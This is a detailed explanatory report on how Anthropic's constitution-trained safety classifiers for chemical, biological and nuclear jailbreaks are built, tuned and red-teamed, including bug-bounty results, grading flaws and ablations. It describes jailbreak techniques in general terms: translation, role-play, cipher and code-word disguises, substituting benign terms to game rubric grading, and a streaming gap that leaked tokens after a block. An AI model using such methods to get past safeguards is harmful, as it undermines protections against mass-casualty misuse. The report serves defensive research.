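# Constitution-Trained Classifiers as a Reusable Safeguard Recipe

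## What these classifiers are and what would make the recipe last

A safety classifier is a machine-learning model that labels text as harmful or harmless. AI developers run such classifiers alongside their large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The classifier checks the user's messages and the model's answers, and stops the exchange if either looks dangerous. The classifiers in this report are meant to stop models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and, more recently, with cyberattacks.

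In January 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, published a way of building these classifiers. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) listed in ordinary language which kinds of content to forbid and which to allow, and called the list a constitution. A language model generated many example prompts and answers from the constitution, and the team trained classifiers on these examples. The recipe is the whole procedure: write the constitution, generate data from it, vary the data, train the classifier, set its thresholds, attack the result, and revise. Anthropic's researchers have since built replacements for those first classifiers. Whether the recipe outlasts the classifiers it produces depends on what one means by lasting.

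### Why refusal training is not enough

Developers already train their models to refuse dangerous requests, which is enough for most users. A jailbreak is a way of prompting that gets around this training. *Jailbroken* (2023), an early analysis of the problem, found that safety training makes bad behavior less likely in normal use but fails against people who try to defeat it. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) restates the two standard explanations for this failure. One is that developers train the same model to be both helpful and safe, so an attacker can make it more likely to help by presenting a request as, for example, research or teaching material. The other is that a model learns language and reasoning from an enormous body of text but learns refusal from a much smaller one, so it can understand many kinds of request that its refusal training never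 covered.

More training of the same sort may not close that gap. *Jailbroken* claimed that more data and scale could not, which is a strong conclusion for a self-described early exploration, but later work points the same way. *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines* (2025) starts from the finding that refusal training generalizes badly to attacks unlike those in the training set. Sharma and colleagues trained the model on attacks that had succeeded, but what it learned did not transfer reliably, for instance from prose to computer code, so they turned to classifiers.

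Anthropic's companion post, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports that 86% of 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts succeeded against a Claude model protected only by its own training, and 4.4% succeeded once classifiers were added. The drop is the informative result, because the 86% does not measure how often jailbreaks work in general. The researchers had chosen strong attacks and discarded prompts that failed even on a helpful-only model, meaning one trained to help and never to refuse.

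A second model can succeed where the first fails because it has a single job, so an attacker can't exploit a tendency to be helpful. It can also examine the answer. A user can disguise a question in many ways, but a useful answer has to contain the dangerous information in some form, and heavy disguise tends to make the answer worse. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% of a set of hard science questions correctly when asked plainly, but only 49% and 32.3% under two jailbreaks that disguised both question and answer. The gap between the two jailbreaks worried them because it suggests that attackers can look for disguises that reduce accuracy less.

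An input classifier checks the prompt. An output classifier checks the answer piece by piece as the language model produces it, without using the prompt. An exchange classifier checks the prompt and answer together. All three can run outside the language model they protect, so a developer can replace them without retraining that model.

### Why defenders concentrate on universal jailbreaks

No classifier catches everything, so a developer has to decide which failures matter most. Sharma and colleagues start with a person without scientific training who wants to build a weapon. He cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one, so he needs reliable answers. The work has many stages, so he needs help with nearly all of his questions, and general textbook knowledge is not enough. A universal jailbreak would give him this help, because it is a single prompting strategy that gets detailed forbidden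 answers to most questions in a domain.

A toy model in the same paper shows why reliability matters so much. It assumes that a project fails if any one of its steps fails. The novice completes a step 95% of the time with an answer as detailed as a helpful-only model would give, and 50% of the time with half that detail. The most successful attacker of the 2025 prototype got fully detailed answers to six of ten questions, so the researchers assumed a 60% chance of full detail at each step and a 40% chance of half, which gives an average success rate of 77% per step. The classifier makes little difference to a single step, but over ten steps it cuts the chance of finishing from about 60% to about 7%. Over fifty steps, Sharma and colleagues put the reduction at five orders of magnitude.

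That last figure shouldn't be taken literally, because the model treats the steps as independent and gives the novice no second try. The researchers point out that a real novice who gets stuck can ask again. But unreliable help is still much less useful to someone who needs it for many successive steps.

The argument fits hacking less well than it fits weapons that take many steps to make. In its July 2026 draft scale for grading the severity of cyber jailbreaks, Anthropic treats breadth as one of four factors. It may also raise the grade of a narrow technique if a single output is bad enough, such as an unknown and critical flaw in widely used software. Testing only for universal jailbreaks would miss that case.

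### Two kinds of error, and the threshold between them

A classifier can let a harmful exchange through or block a harmless one. The second mistake is a false positive, or false alarm. Most classifiers of this kind produce a score, and the developer picks a threshold above which the system blocks the exchange.

Suppose a service handles a million exchanges a day, of which 100 are harmful. With the threshold at 0.9, the classifier blocks 70 of the harmful exchanges and 500 harmless ones. When the developer lowers the threshold to 0.5, it blocks 95 harmful exchanges and 5,000 harmless ones. That is 25 more correct blocks and 4,500 more false alarms, and fewer than one block in fifty is now correct. The refusal rate, which counts correct and mistaken blocks together, has risen from 0.057% to 0.51%, although the classifier itself has not improved.

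Developers set a limit on false alarms and then catch as much as they can within it. Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of thresholds and kept the one that stopped the most jailbreaks within set limits, such as at most 0.5% more false alarms on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs. For Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026 with strong cyber safeguards, Anthropic instead chose to accept more false alarms. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a deliberate "safety margin" of probably harmless requests that the classifiers block so that fewer harmful ones get through.

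Error rates also depend heavily on whose requests are measured. The first prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chat site. Its successor raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, a difference of 19 conversations, which is too few to rule out chance. But it wrongly blocked 1.5% of the chemistry questions in one standard test and 26% of those in a harder one. A working chemist might therefore have found it very frustrating, even though most people would hardly have noticed it.

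### Three things called a constitution

Anthropic uses the word "constitution" for three different texts. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) used about ten short principles to train a better-behaved assistant. The model criticized its own answers against a principle and rewrote them, and the team trained it on the rewritten versions. In a second stage, a model compared pairs of answers by the same principles, and the team used those comparisons for further training.

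The second text is the document that sets out Claude's values. When Anthropic published a new version in January 2026, it said it had moved from a list of standalone principles to explaining its reasons. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) generally favors good judgment over strict rules, but accepts that clear rules make sense where errors would have severe consequences, where judgment may not be robust enough, or where the lack of firm commitments would invite manipulation.

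A classifier's constitution falls entirely within that exception. It is a list of content categories used to label examples. Anthropic's illustration allows recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. The published list for chemical weapons forbids, among other things, help with acquiring or producing the most tightly controlled agents. It allows school chemistry and water purification, and also counterfeiting money and running a phishing scam. The last two entries teach this particular classifier that such requests are outside its scope, and don't imply that Anthropic approves of them. From here on, "constitution" means a list of this third kind unless otherwise noted.

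### The parts that could last or perish separately

"The classifier" is shorthand for at least seven things, and they need not age together.

| Part | What it consists of | What would make it obsolete |
|---|---|---|
| Written rules | Categories of forbidden and allowed content | A new harm, or a new view of what is dangerous |
| Data-generation procedure | The prompts and filters that turn rules into labeled examples | A better source of examples, or classifiers that need none |
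| List of data variations | Translations, paraphrases and known disguises applied to the examples | A disguise that is not on the list |
| Trained weights | The numbers inside the classifier that result from training | A change in any row above, or a better model to start from |
| Thresholds | The scores above which the system blocks | Different traffic, or less patience with false alarms |
| Serving design | Which classifiers run, in what order, on which text | An attack through a gap in the arrangement, or its running cost |
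| Testing protocol | Target questions, paid attackers and a grading method | Attackers with other aims or methods |

In practice, these parts can change or fail separately. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the serving design, the underlying models and the thresholds, but kept the 2025 method of generating synthetic data and much the same testing protocol. When the prototype was tested, one apparent universal jailbreak exploited a fault in the serving system. The output classifier had correctly flagged the answer, but the system went on to send up to 128 more tokens (words or pieces of words).

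The parts also depend on one another. Sharma and colleagues found that including training examples generated from the allowed side of the constitution improved the classifiers' robustness to attacks by over 40%, compared with leaving them out. A classifier trained on examples of harmless chemistry gives such text lower scores, so the developer can lower the blocking threshold and catch more attacks without exceeding the limit on false alarms.

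The recipe changed between its first two runs. The prototype's training data included attacks invented by a language model. The team left these out for the next classifiers because the supposedly harmless examples among them were too close to the forbidden categories and interfered with training. The claim that the recipe lasts can be tested only if some steps stay fixed. It is reasonable to fix three: developers generate examples from written rules, train the classifier on them, and use its failures to revise the rules and the data. By this definition, a developer who keeps the rules but drops the generated examples is no longer using the recipe.

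### What would count for and against

Sharma and colleagues claim that a developer can adapt the safeguards to new threats by updating the constitution, and that the same data can train other kinds of safeguard. If so, a developer should be able to reuse the recipe in five kinds of situation, each time with much less work than starting over.

A new harm is the simplest of these cases, since the developer writes new rules and leaves the rest of the system unchanged. When the protected model changes, an outside classifier can in principle be reused, but a probe, a small classifier that reads the protected model's internal activations, must be retrained. A new attack may require additions to the list of variations, and too many false alarms may require changes to the constitution's rules on allowed content. The last case is a new developer adopting the recipe. Sharma and colleagues withheld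 some details for security and added a list of easily missed tips, so it is unclear how much of the recipe is written down and how much only one team knows.

Any case where the developer had to collect examples by hand or devise a new method would count against the claim that the recipe is reusable. A repair that catches more attacks only by blocking more harmless requests would also count against it, because lowering the old classifier's threshold might have worked as well. Much of the evidence comes from Anthropic, which has a stake in the answer.

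### Three rival views

The trained classifier, rather than the recipe, could be considered the asset, but Anthropic's practice of updating its classifiers suggests that the weights alone don't protect people for long. Sharma and colleagues found that robustness rises with the size of the classifier, the amount of training data and the number of variations, and the weights hold the results of all that work. Thousands of hours of testing also apply only to one particular set of weights, so a retrained classifier has to be tested again before people can trust it as much. But fixed weights can't adapt to new attacks. In February 2025 Anthropic opened a guarded model to public attack for a week and left the classifiers unchanged. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants had by the end, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic notes that they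 had quicker feedback than a real attacker would and that it would normally have updated the classifiers during the week.

A second view holds that only the written rules last. Rules in plain language can be kept through any change of model, and a strong enough model might apply them directly, without generated data. That did not work well in 2025, when classifiers trained on a small Claude model outperformed a larger model that was only given instructions, and cost less to run. Models have improved a great deal since then. But written rules also go out of date. Anthropic's 2026 rules for cyber requests aim to block the discovery of software flaws that other widely available models cannot easily find, so the same rule will cover fewer flaws as those models improve.

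Cunningham and colleagues accept that no defense is perfectly robust and that adversaries typically find ways around defenses that used to work. Anthropic says that full robustness is probably impossible. A defense that sometimes fails can still be worth having if repairing it takes less time and money than finding new attacks, so whether the recipe lasts is partly a question of speed and cost. Evidence that it won't last would be a bypass that survives repeated retraining, or attackers who find a new bypass each time before the developer has finished running the recipe.

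## The 2025 prototype and how it was trained

Sharma and colleagues built their prototype to stop Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) from answering questions about CBRN weapons. They began with written rules, trained two classifiers, and then paid outsiders to try to get past them. None of the outsiders got all the answers they wanted. But the prototype refused so many ordinary requests that Anthropic could not have offered it to customers, which limits what one can conclude from the outsiders' failure.

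### From rules to labeled examples

The constitution that Sharma and colleagues printed in full belongs to the prototype's successor, which covers only chemical weapons, but it shows how the forbidden and allowed categories work together. The harmless side is much longer than the harmful one and includes the purification of natural gas, scaling up agricultural production, ordering a product on Amazon, and developing release systems for a computer program. Each of these uses words from a forbidden activity in an innocent setting, presumably so that the classifier can't rely on spotting words like "purification".

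*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a paper on a later classifier of the same general kind, gives a reason for describing both harmful and legitimate requests. A topic such as violence or cyber abuse includes both, so a list of topics can't teach a classifier where to draw the line within a topic.

For example, one entry in the constitution forbids the purification of restricted chemicals, and another allows the purification of natural gas. A helpful-only model writes many questions under each entry, including forbidden ones that an ordinary assistant would refuse to write. It then writes both harmful and harmless answers. A question about a restricted chemical might get one answer that explains how to purify it and another that explains only why governments control it. The output classifier needs this contrast because it never sees the question. If every answer that mentioned the chemical were harmful,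 the classifier could learn to block any answer that names it.

Even a helpful-only model sometimes refuses, so another language model removes accidental refusals from the harmful answers. If these refusals stayed in, the classifier would learn to treat refusing as harmful. Sharma and colleagues list this filtering among their easily missed tips, along with removing off-topic answers.

The team then made altered copies of the examples. It translated and paraphrased them, changed the system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer places before a conversation), rewrote examples in the style of known jailbreaks, and combined several of these changes. The changes should not affect the meaning, so each copy can keep its label. Translating a question into French or putting it inside a role-play doesn't change whether it is harmless, like one about natural gas, or harmful, like one about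 purifying a nerve agent. The prototype's training set contained altered copies of both harmless and harmful examples. Without the harmless copies, a classifier could learn to treat French as a sign of harm.

To generate less familiar attacks, the researchers used automated red teaming, in which a language model read descriptions of known jailbreaks and created new ones. The model outlined a whole conversation in stages and then wrote out each stage, which produced long attacks spread over several messages. Successful attacks went into a pool that the model could use as examples for its next attempts.

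Many of these apparent successes drew out something harmful that did not answer the original question, and training on them made the classifiers worse. The team compared each answer with the one a helpful-only model gave to the original question without the attack, and kept only the attacks whose answers overlapped enough. It balanced them with a nearly equal number of harmless questions about dangerous subjects, such as whether international law bans chemical weapons. Together, these attacks and harmless questions generally made up less than 2% of the training examples.

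The training set also included harmless text that did not come from the constitution. Contractors supplied some of this text, so Anthropic did not need to use its customers' conversations. The prototype was also trained on preference-modeling data, which developers normally use to teach a model which of two answers people prefer.

People still had to write the rules, the instructions for the generating model and the filters, but they did not have to collect and label dangerous examples one at a time. This is the main reason to think a developer could run the recipe again cheaply. Sharma and colleagues say that when they noticed weaknesses during development, they could adapt the classifiers quickly, with no manual data collection, but they give no figures for the time or money a repair took.

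### The input classifier

The team first used ordinary language models with written instructions as classifiers, and had outside organizations attack them. It then switched to trained classifiers because training lets developers correct weaknesses systematically.

Both of the prototype's classifiers started as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model they were meant to protect. The input classifier is still a language model. A template describes the task, presents the user's text, and ends with an unfinished sentence about whether the dialogue was harmful, and the classifier's prediction of the next word serves as the verdict.

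The published template, which again comes from the chemical-weapons successor, covers more than dangerous chemistry. It instructs the classifier to flag any attempt to teach the model a cipher, a new language or another form of encryption, whatever the hidden content, and to flag text too garbled to understand. This is because the output classifier can miss harmful content written in code. If the user and the model refer to a dangerous chemical by the name of a kitchen ingredient, the answer reads like a recipe, and a classifier that sees only the answer has little evidence of harm. The prototype's input classifier therefore also learned to block attempts to set up such a code. The drawback of such a broad rule is that it also covers a novelist who wants help with an invented language.

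### The output classifier and its loss

A chatbot usually shows its answer while the model is still writing it. A classifier that waited for the end would either delay the answer or score it after the user had seen it, so the output classifier gives a score after every token. It uses a value head, a small added layer that turns the language model's internal state into a single number. In a later comparison, Sharma and colleagues found that the next-word format was more accurate for output classifiers too, but they kept the value head because it made checking a stream of tokens simpler.

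Training adjusts the classifier to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong its predictions are. For an answer of *T* tokens the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(y,t_{1:T})=\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NTP}}(t_{1:T})+\sum_{T'=1}^{T}\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BCE}}\big(y,\;p(y=1\mid t_{1:T'})\big)$$

The label *y* is 1 if the whole answer is harmful and 0 otherwise. The first term is the usual next-token prediction loss, weighted by λ. It acts as a regularizer, discouraging the model from fitting the new task so closely that it loses its general language ability.

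The second term uses binary cross-entropy (BCE) to penalize errors in *p*, the classifier's estimate of the probability that the answer is harmful. BCE equals −log *p* for a harmful answer and −log(1 − *p*) for a harmless one, so it is close to zero when the classifier is confident and right, and very large when it is confident and wrong. The sum includes one BCE value for every prefix of the answer, from the first token alone to the full answer.

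Every prefix gets the label of the complete answer, even if the dangerous part comes much later. One practical reason is that the pipeline labels whole answers, and nobody marks the token at which an answer becomes dangerous. This labeling also trains the classifier to estimate, after fifty tokens for example, the chance that the finished answer will be harmful, so the system can stop an answer before the dangerous part appears.

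The drawback is that some openings are harmless. In their 2026 follow-up, Cunningham and colleagues consider two answers that begin with the same harmless words, but only one turns harmful. The loss pushes the score for the shared opening toward 0.5. More generally, the loss is lowest when an opening's score equals the share of training answers with that opening that end up harmful. A training set for a weapons classifier probably contains a much larger share of harmful answers than ordinary traffic does, so a harmless answer on a sensitive subject may start with too high a score.

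Scoring each token separately also doesn't match how the classifier is used on a live answer. Suppose the classifier scores the five tokens of a harmless answer at 0.1, 0.2, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. If each score counts separately, the 0.7 is one mistake among five, and the cross-entropy terms add up to about 2.0. But with a threshold of 0.6, the system would cut the answer off at the third token, and the low scores after it would make no difference.

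Sharma and colleagues dealt with this by switching to a running maximum, where each position takes the highest score so far. The five scores become 0.1, 0.2, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.7, and the loss rises to about 3.9, so training penalizes the false alarm much more. The change also helps with harmful answers, because a classifier that has scored the harmful part highly no longer has to keep its score high through a harmless closing paragraph.

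Using the running maximum from the start can make training unstable, because only the highest-scoring token receives a correction. The team therefore blended the two methods:

$$p(y=1\mid t_{1:T'})=(1-\omega)\,\sigma(z_{T'})+\omega\max_{\tau\le T'}\sigma(z_\tau)$$

Here *z* is the raw output of the value head at a given token, and σ converts it into a value between 0 and 1. The weight ω starts at 0, so at first every token counts separately. It rises linearly to 1 over the first three-quarters of training, after which only the running maximum counts.

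A classifier can judge a finished answer correctly and still fail to stop harmful text before the user sees it. The researchers tested the successor for this by cutting off answers at the token where the output classifier would have stopped them. In 117 of 10,000 attacks, the text the user would already have seen was harmful.

### Paying outsiders to attack it

Anthropic tested the prototype through a bug bounty, a program that pays outsiders for finding flaws. Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* reported the plan on August 8, 2024. Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* invited applications for early access to the unreleased safeguards and offered up to $15,000 for a new universal jailbreak. Anthropic partnered with HackerOne, a company that runs such programs.

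About 800 people applied. A Claude model graded their written answers for effort, skill and ethics, and Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people, nearly all of them from this pool. Most had some experience of jailbreaking. The researchers counted 183 as active, meaning they had sent at least 15 queries and encountered the classifiers at least three times.

The participants had two months to get the system to answer ten CBRN questions. The researchers told them how the system was built and, for most of the program, let them resubmit once after learning which of their answers had passed. This was more help than a real attacker would get. Payment rose with the number of questions answered. The program paid $95,000 in total, including almost $3,000 for completing surveys.

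The researchers used the surveys to estimate how many hours participants had spent. They divided the usage logs into blocks of time, counted each block in which a participant sent a query, and chose the block length that best matched the hours reported by 69 participants. This gave a total of 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The "over 3,000 hours" in the paper's abstract therefore conservatively uses the low end of the interval. Participants may have exaggerated their hours, though, which would inflate the whole estimate. The average is about 26 hours per active participant, a serious effort for a hobbyist but a small one for an organized group.

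Participants submitted 113 reports, and 85 remained after the team removed those that were invalid, off-topic or replaced by a resubmission. No report answered all ten questions with even half the detail of a helpful-only model, though nine answered more than six at that level. When the researchers required the same detail as a helpful-only model, no report answered more than five questions, and no participant answered more than six across all their reports.

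The stricter results may slightly overstate how well the classifiers work. Participants earned their money once an answer had half the detail, and they learned only whether they had reached that threshold, so they had no reason to keep working for a fuller answer. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that better incentives might have produced stronger attacks.

Simon Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, was disappointed that Anthropic had made a single universal jailbreak the goal. He argued on his blog that a jailbreak that works on only some of the questions would still expose concerning gaps. The results for individual questions partly support him. Only four reports contained half the detail on the most resistant question, but more than thirty did on the easiest. The classifiers made it hard to get a whole series of answers, which the researchers thought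 a novice would need, but someone who needed only one of the easier answers had a much better chance.

### How the team graded the answers

The researchers could not check every answer by trying it out, so they used a rubric, a checklist of the points a useful answer would contain. For each question, they collected five answers from a helpful-only model. A language model extracted the key phrases from each answer, grouped them by topic, and merged the five lists into one, keeping the points most answers shared. Another model then counted how many of the rubric's topics an attacker's answer covered.

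The pass mark depended on how well the helpful-only model did on its own checklist. Its answers usually covered about two-thirds of the topics, so "half the detail" meant about a third of the checklist. With a checklist of twelve topics, a typical helpful-only answer would cover eight, and an attacker's answer would pass with four.

Grading an answer by the number of topics it covers can reward answers that would not help anyone build a weapon. One question asked how to extract a toxin from a plant. A participant replaced the toxin with "protein" and the plant with "bean", and got an answer that covered eight of the twelve topics. An answer to the real question from a helpful-only model covered ten. The scores were close, but when the researchers read both answers, they judged the protein answer less useful for the harmful purpose because it lacked the specific steps. Other participants asked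 for very long answers, which are more likely to touch on many topics.

These were the two main methods in the most successful reports. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the attackers had mostly found weaknesses in the grading rather than in the classifiers. That is plausible, and it would mean the bounty overstated what the attackers achieved. But the conclusion rests on the researchers' own reading of the reports, and they have an interest in reaching it. For their later automated tests, they added a step that the bounty had lacked, in which a model judged whether the answer actually addressed the question.

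A rubric can also miss a harmful answer when an attacker gets a workable method that differs from the one the helpful-only model usually gives, because the answer would match few of the expected phrases. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their grading may have produced both false positives and false negatives.

Later research on other graders gives reason to doubt that such errors cancel out. *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) found that widely used graders built on GPT-4 overestimated the success of attacks by 27% on average. Bin Safi (2026), in *The Missing Compliance Class*, found the opposite error. She varied the grading model while keeping the attacks, answers and grading categories the same. One small model classified none of 900 responses as compliant, though it agreed with the reference grader on 78% of them. Relying on its grades would have made an unsafe model appear safe.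 *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) concludes that reported success rates can depend more on the grader than on the attack.

The graders that failed in Bin Safi's study were much smaller than the leading models, and *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* also tested only small judges, so neither result necessarily applies to Anthropic's grader. Anthropic examined a grader of its own after the public demonstration of February 2025. Its companion post reports that the grader had refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and that rerunning it would have changed the outcome for 0.26% of them. Both figures are small, but they mostly concern refusals to grade rather than the harder problem of telling a usable answer from one that merely covers the right topics.

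### Which layer stopped the attacks

To see what each defense contributed, Sharma and colleagues ran a random tenth of the participants' queries against different versions of the system. They counted an attack as successful if the answer had at least half the detail of a helpful-only model's answer. About 16% of the queries succeeded against the helpful-only model, and about 14% against the model with its normal safety training. An input classifier reduced this to 2%, and input and output classifiers together reduced it to 0.5%.

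The 16% seems surprisingly low for a model that never refuses. This is probably because participants had changed their questions so much to get past the safeguards that the answers no longer contained what the original questions asked for. The comparison may therefore understate the effect of the classifiers, which blocked most of the attacks that would have worked and also reduced the number of such attacks by pushing participants to distort their questions.

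Safety training stopped only about one in eight of the attacks that worked on the helpful-only model. The output classifier gets credit only for catching what the input classifier had missed, so the figures don't show how well it would have done alone. The 0.5% rate is per query, and a persistent attacker can send thousands of queries, so the team needed the bounty as well as this comparison.

### The price in refused requests

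The prototype would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat site. Very few people ask a chatbot about weapons of mass destruction, so nearly all of those refusals would have been false alarms. The researchers had deliberately favored robustness when designing the classifiers and setting the thresholds.

The prototype refused almost half of ordinary traffic, which weakens the bounty as evidence, since a system that refused everything would have passed the same test perfectly. The attackers were trying to make forbidden questions look innocent, but the prototype also blocked many innocent questions. The test shows that a classifier trained on generated examples can frustrate experienced attackers when its makers don't have to keep it usable for other people.

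The high refusal rate was an avoidable result of the recipe. Sharma and colleagues list an explicit harmless constitution among the successor's improvements, but elsewhere in the paper they describe the change as expanding an existing one. In both accounts, the prototype had less guidance on what to allow. An improved version for the same CBRN rules refused about 1.74% of Claude.ai traffic and let through fewer of the sampled attacks. However, the participants had not designed those attacks to defeat it.

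People later attacked a system of the same two-part design at a refusal rate that customers could accept. Cunningham and colleagues trained an input classifier and an output classifier on synthetic data from CBRN rules, and set the thresholds so that the system refused 0.1% of WildChat conversations. After a self-reported average of 27 hours, attackers found four jailbreaks that got answers to all eight target questions with half the detail of an unguarded model's. The comparison with the prototype is inexact because the classifiers, the protected model and the questions had all changed, and the attackers sent 695,000 queries. But 27 hours is close to the average time that an active participant spent on the prototype. The prototype's clean record on its ten questions was probably due in large part to how often it refused.

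The prototype's clearest success for the recipe was that a team could generate enough useful examples from written rules to train a working classifier, without first collecting a large set of real weapons questions. The researchers did not train a second classifier on collected examples and compare the two at the same refusal rate, so they did not show that generated examples are better than collected ones. The prototype was also the first run, so it could not show how much work the next one would take.

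## Chemical and nuclear weapons as further uses of the recipe

Sharma and colleagues ran the recipe a second time before publishing it. They wrote a constitution that covered only chemical weapons, trained new input and output classifiers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, and used them to guard Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), the October 2024 version. Haiku is smaller and cheaper than the model behind the prototype's classifiers. The prototype's rules had already covered chemical weapons, so this run narrowed the subject rather than moving to a new harm. It was a better test of whether the same procedure could produce classifiers that customers would tolerate.

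### What the team changed

The half of the new constitution that defines forbidden content takes its definitions from the Chemical Weapons Convention. This half covers every stage from acquiring a Schedule 1 chemical to planning its release, as well as ways to evade export controls and suppliers' checks on orders. The researchers could use the treaty's existing classification of chemicals by how tightly states should control them instead of creating their own.

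The allowed half contains three lists: harmless chemistry, such as fireworks, perfume and soap; harmful requests outside chemistry, such as hacking into a power grid; and harmless requests about anything else, from gardening to game theory. This half was much larger than before. The team also generated more training data, applied more variations to it and chose better training settings.

It then had to pick a threshold for each of the two classifiers within its limits on false alarms. Besides the limit of half a percentage point on multi-turn WildChat conversations, a pair of thresholds could add at most five points on OR-Bench, a benchmark for excessive refusals, and block at most 5% of WildChat's single-question conversations.

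Choosing the thresholds together helps because the two classifiers make different mistakes. If the input classifier causes most of the false alarms, the developer can raise its threshold and lower the output classifier's. A system that blocked 5% of ordinary questions would annoy many people, but these limits are maximums, and the increase on Anthropic's own traffic was much smaller.

### How the attacks were built and how many succeeded

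The team wrote ten questions about chemical weapons and disguised them with "jailbreak primitives", small tricks that an attacker can combine. One attack might translate a question, place it inside a role-play and ask for the answer in a cipher. The team drew the tricks from published jailbreaks, attacks that Anthropic's testers had devised against prototypes, and text transformations such as encryption, translation and rewording by a language model.

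Many of these tricks also appeared in the classifiers' training data, so the classifiers might have scored well only because they had learned those particular tricks. Sharma and colleagues therefore set aside 5,681 attempts that used only tricks absent from the training variations. These included some new jailbreaks and some designed specifically to get past classifiers.

The unguarded model refused 14% of the held-out attempts, and the guarded system refused over 95%. Anthropic's companion post gives the same percentages for 10,000 generated prompts and doesn't mention a held-out subset, so it is not entirely clear which set the figures describe.

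The grading was more lenient than in the bug bounty. An answer now passed if it covered a quarter as many topics as a typical helpful-only answer, with a minimum of two, and if a language model agreed that it answered the original question. If a helpful-only answer covered eight topics, two were enough here, while the bounty required four. The graders also decoded answers written in cipher before scoring them. A high pass mark therefore does not explain the low success rate.

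The held-out attempts may not have been fully held out, because the team chose its two thresholds by counting how many attacks from its jailbreak collection each pair of values caught. This probably improved the score very little, since there were only two numbers to set.

The output classifier did better on held-out attacks than on familiar ones. Sharma and colleagues suggest two reasons. First, the held-out prompts were disguised in ways new to the input classifier, but the answers they produced could look much like those in the output classifier's training data. Second, the held-out set contained more jailbreaks that damaged the protected model's answers, and garbled answers tend to look suspicious. If they are right, part of the good result on held-out attacks came from attacks that would have given a weapon-maker poor answers anyway.

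### What users and Anthropic paid for it

Refusals rose by only 0.38 percentage points in the sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, so Anthropic could have offered customers a system like that, but not the prototype.

The classifiers raised the refusal rate about nine times as much in chemistry conversations as in general traffic. The researchers used a language model to find chemistry conversations in WildChat and sampled 1,000 of them. The protected model refused 3.6% of these on its own, and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%, roughly doubling the refusals.

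Larger classifiers generally raised fewer false alarms on the standard chemistry tests, where the rate had reached 26% on the harder set, so Sharma and colleagues expect the problem to shrink as models improve. That is plausible, because telling advanced chemistry from weapons chemistry requires a good understanding of chemistry. But they compared classifiers of different sizes with robustness fixed at 20%, far below what a working safeguard needs. A classifier that has to catch nearly every attack must use a lower threshold, where extra size may reduce false alarms less.

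The classifiers added an estimated 23.7% to the cost of running the model. The researchers calculated this by counting the tokens each classifier would process in 1,000 real exchanges and pricing them at Anthropic's public rates. The average prompt, including any earlier conversation and attached documents, had about 19,300 tokens, and the average answer had about 600, so the input classifier processed about 97% of the tokens.

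The overhead therefore depends mostly on how much cheaper a token is for the classifier's model than for the protected model. Guarding Sonnet with classifiers of its own size would cost much more. The estimate assumes an efficient setup that caches the classifiers' standing instructions and runs the output classifier once on the complete answer, and a live service could cost more.

### Which ingredients mattered

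Sharma and colleagues changed many things at once, so the headline results don't show which changes helped. To find out, they ran ablations, experiments that remove or vary one ingredient while keeping the others fixed. They measured how many attacks each classifier caught at a fixed rate of false alarms, so a classifier could not look better simply by blocking more.

The team trained classifiers from five sizes of model in the Claude 3 Sonnet series on the same amount of data, and the larger ones caught more attacks. Larger input classifiers also handled unfamiliar attacks better, with a smaller gap between their scores on familiar and held-out attacks. Haiku classifiers did better when trained on more data. Adding variations generally helped too, even though that experiment used only a quarter of the training text.

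More computing power can supply these ingredients, but someone has to write the allowed half of the constitution. Leaving that half out was among the changes that reduced robustness most, even though the classifiers still trained on a fixed pool of ordinary harmless text. To learn the boundary, a classifier seems to need harmless examples chosen with the forbidden ones in mind, not just plenty of harmless conversation.

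The researchers removed each of the three lists in turn. Performance dropped each time, especially for the output classifier, so the gardening advice was useful as well as the harmless chemistry. No single list was the most important for both classifiers. In preliminary experiments, the researchers also identified the harmless subjects that a classifier blocked too often, added them to the constitution and retrained the classifier, and false alarms fell. This is the repair step of the recipe on a small scale, but the paper gives no figures for it.

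The classifier's performance also depends on the model a developer starts from. The team compared three versions of Haiku: one trained only to predict text, one also trained to be a helpful and harmless assistant, and one given further training to be helpful even with harmful requests. The first made the best classifier. A likely reason is that assistant training already teaches a model what to treat as harmful, which can conflict with the constitution. For example, an assistant may treat every discussion of explosives as dangerous, while the constitution covers only chemical weapons.

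Attacks invented by a language model had improved the team's classifiers for the broad CBRN rules, but the team left them out of this run because the accompanying harmless examples were too close to the forbidden categories. Closeness alone can't be the problem, because *HaloGuard 1.0* describes deliberately writing harmless examples that share a topic and vocabulary with harmful ones but differ in intent. Closeness probably helps only when the label is clearly right. Someone rerunning the recipe on a new subject would have to check this step again.

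### Instructions instead of training

A developer could skip the training and tell a language model what to look for. Sharma and colleagues compared their classifiers with three versions of this approach, all using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a larger model than Haiku. One version had only instructions, another reasoned in writing before giving a verdict, and the third also had 32 worked examples. The trained classifiers stopped the most attacks, added the fewest refusals and cost the least to run.

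They cost less mainly because Haiku is cheaper than Sonnet. The version that reasoned first also generated about 230 tokens for each prompt and 250 for each answer, whereas a trained output classifier generates none.

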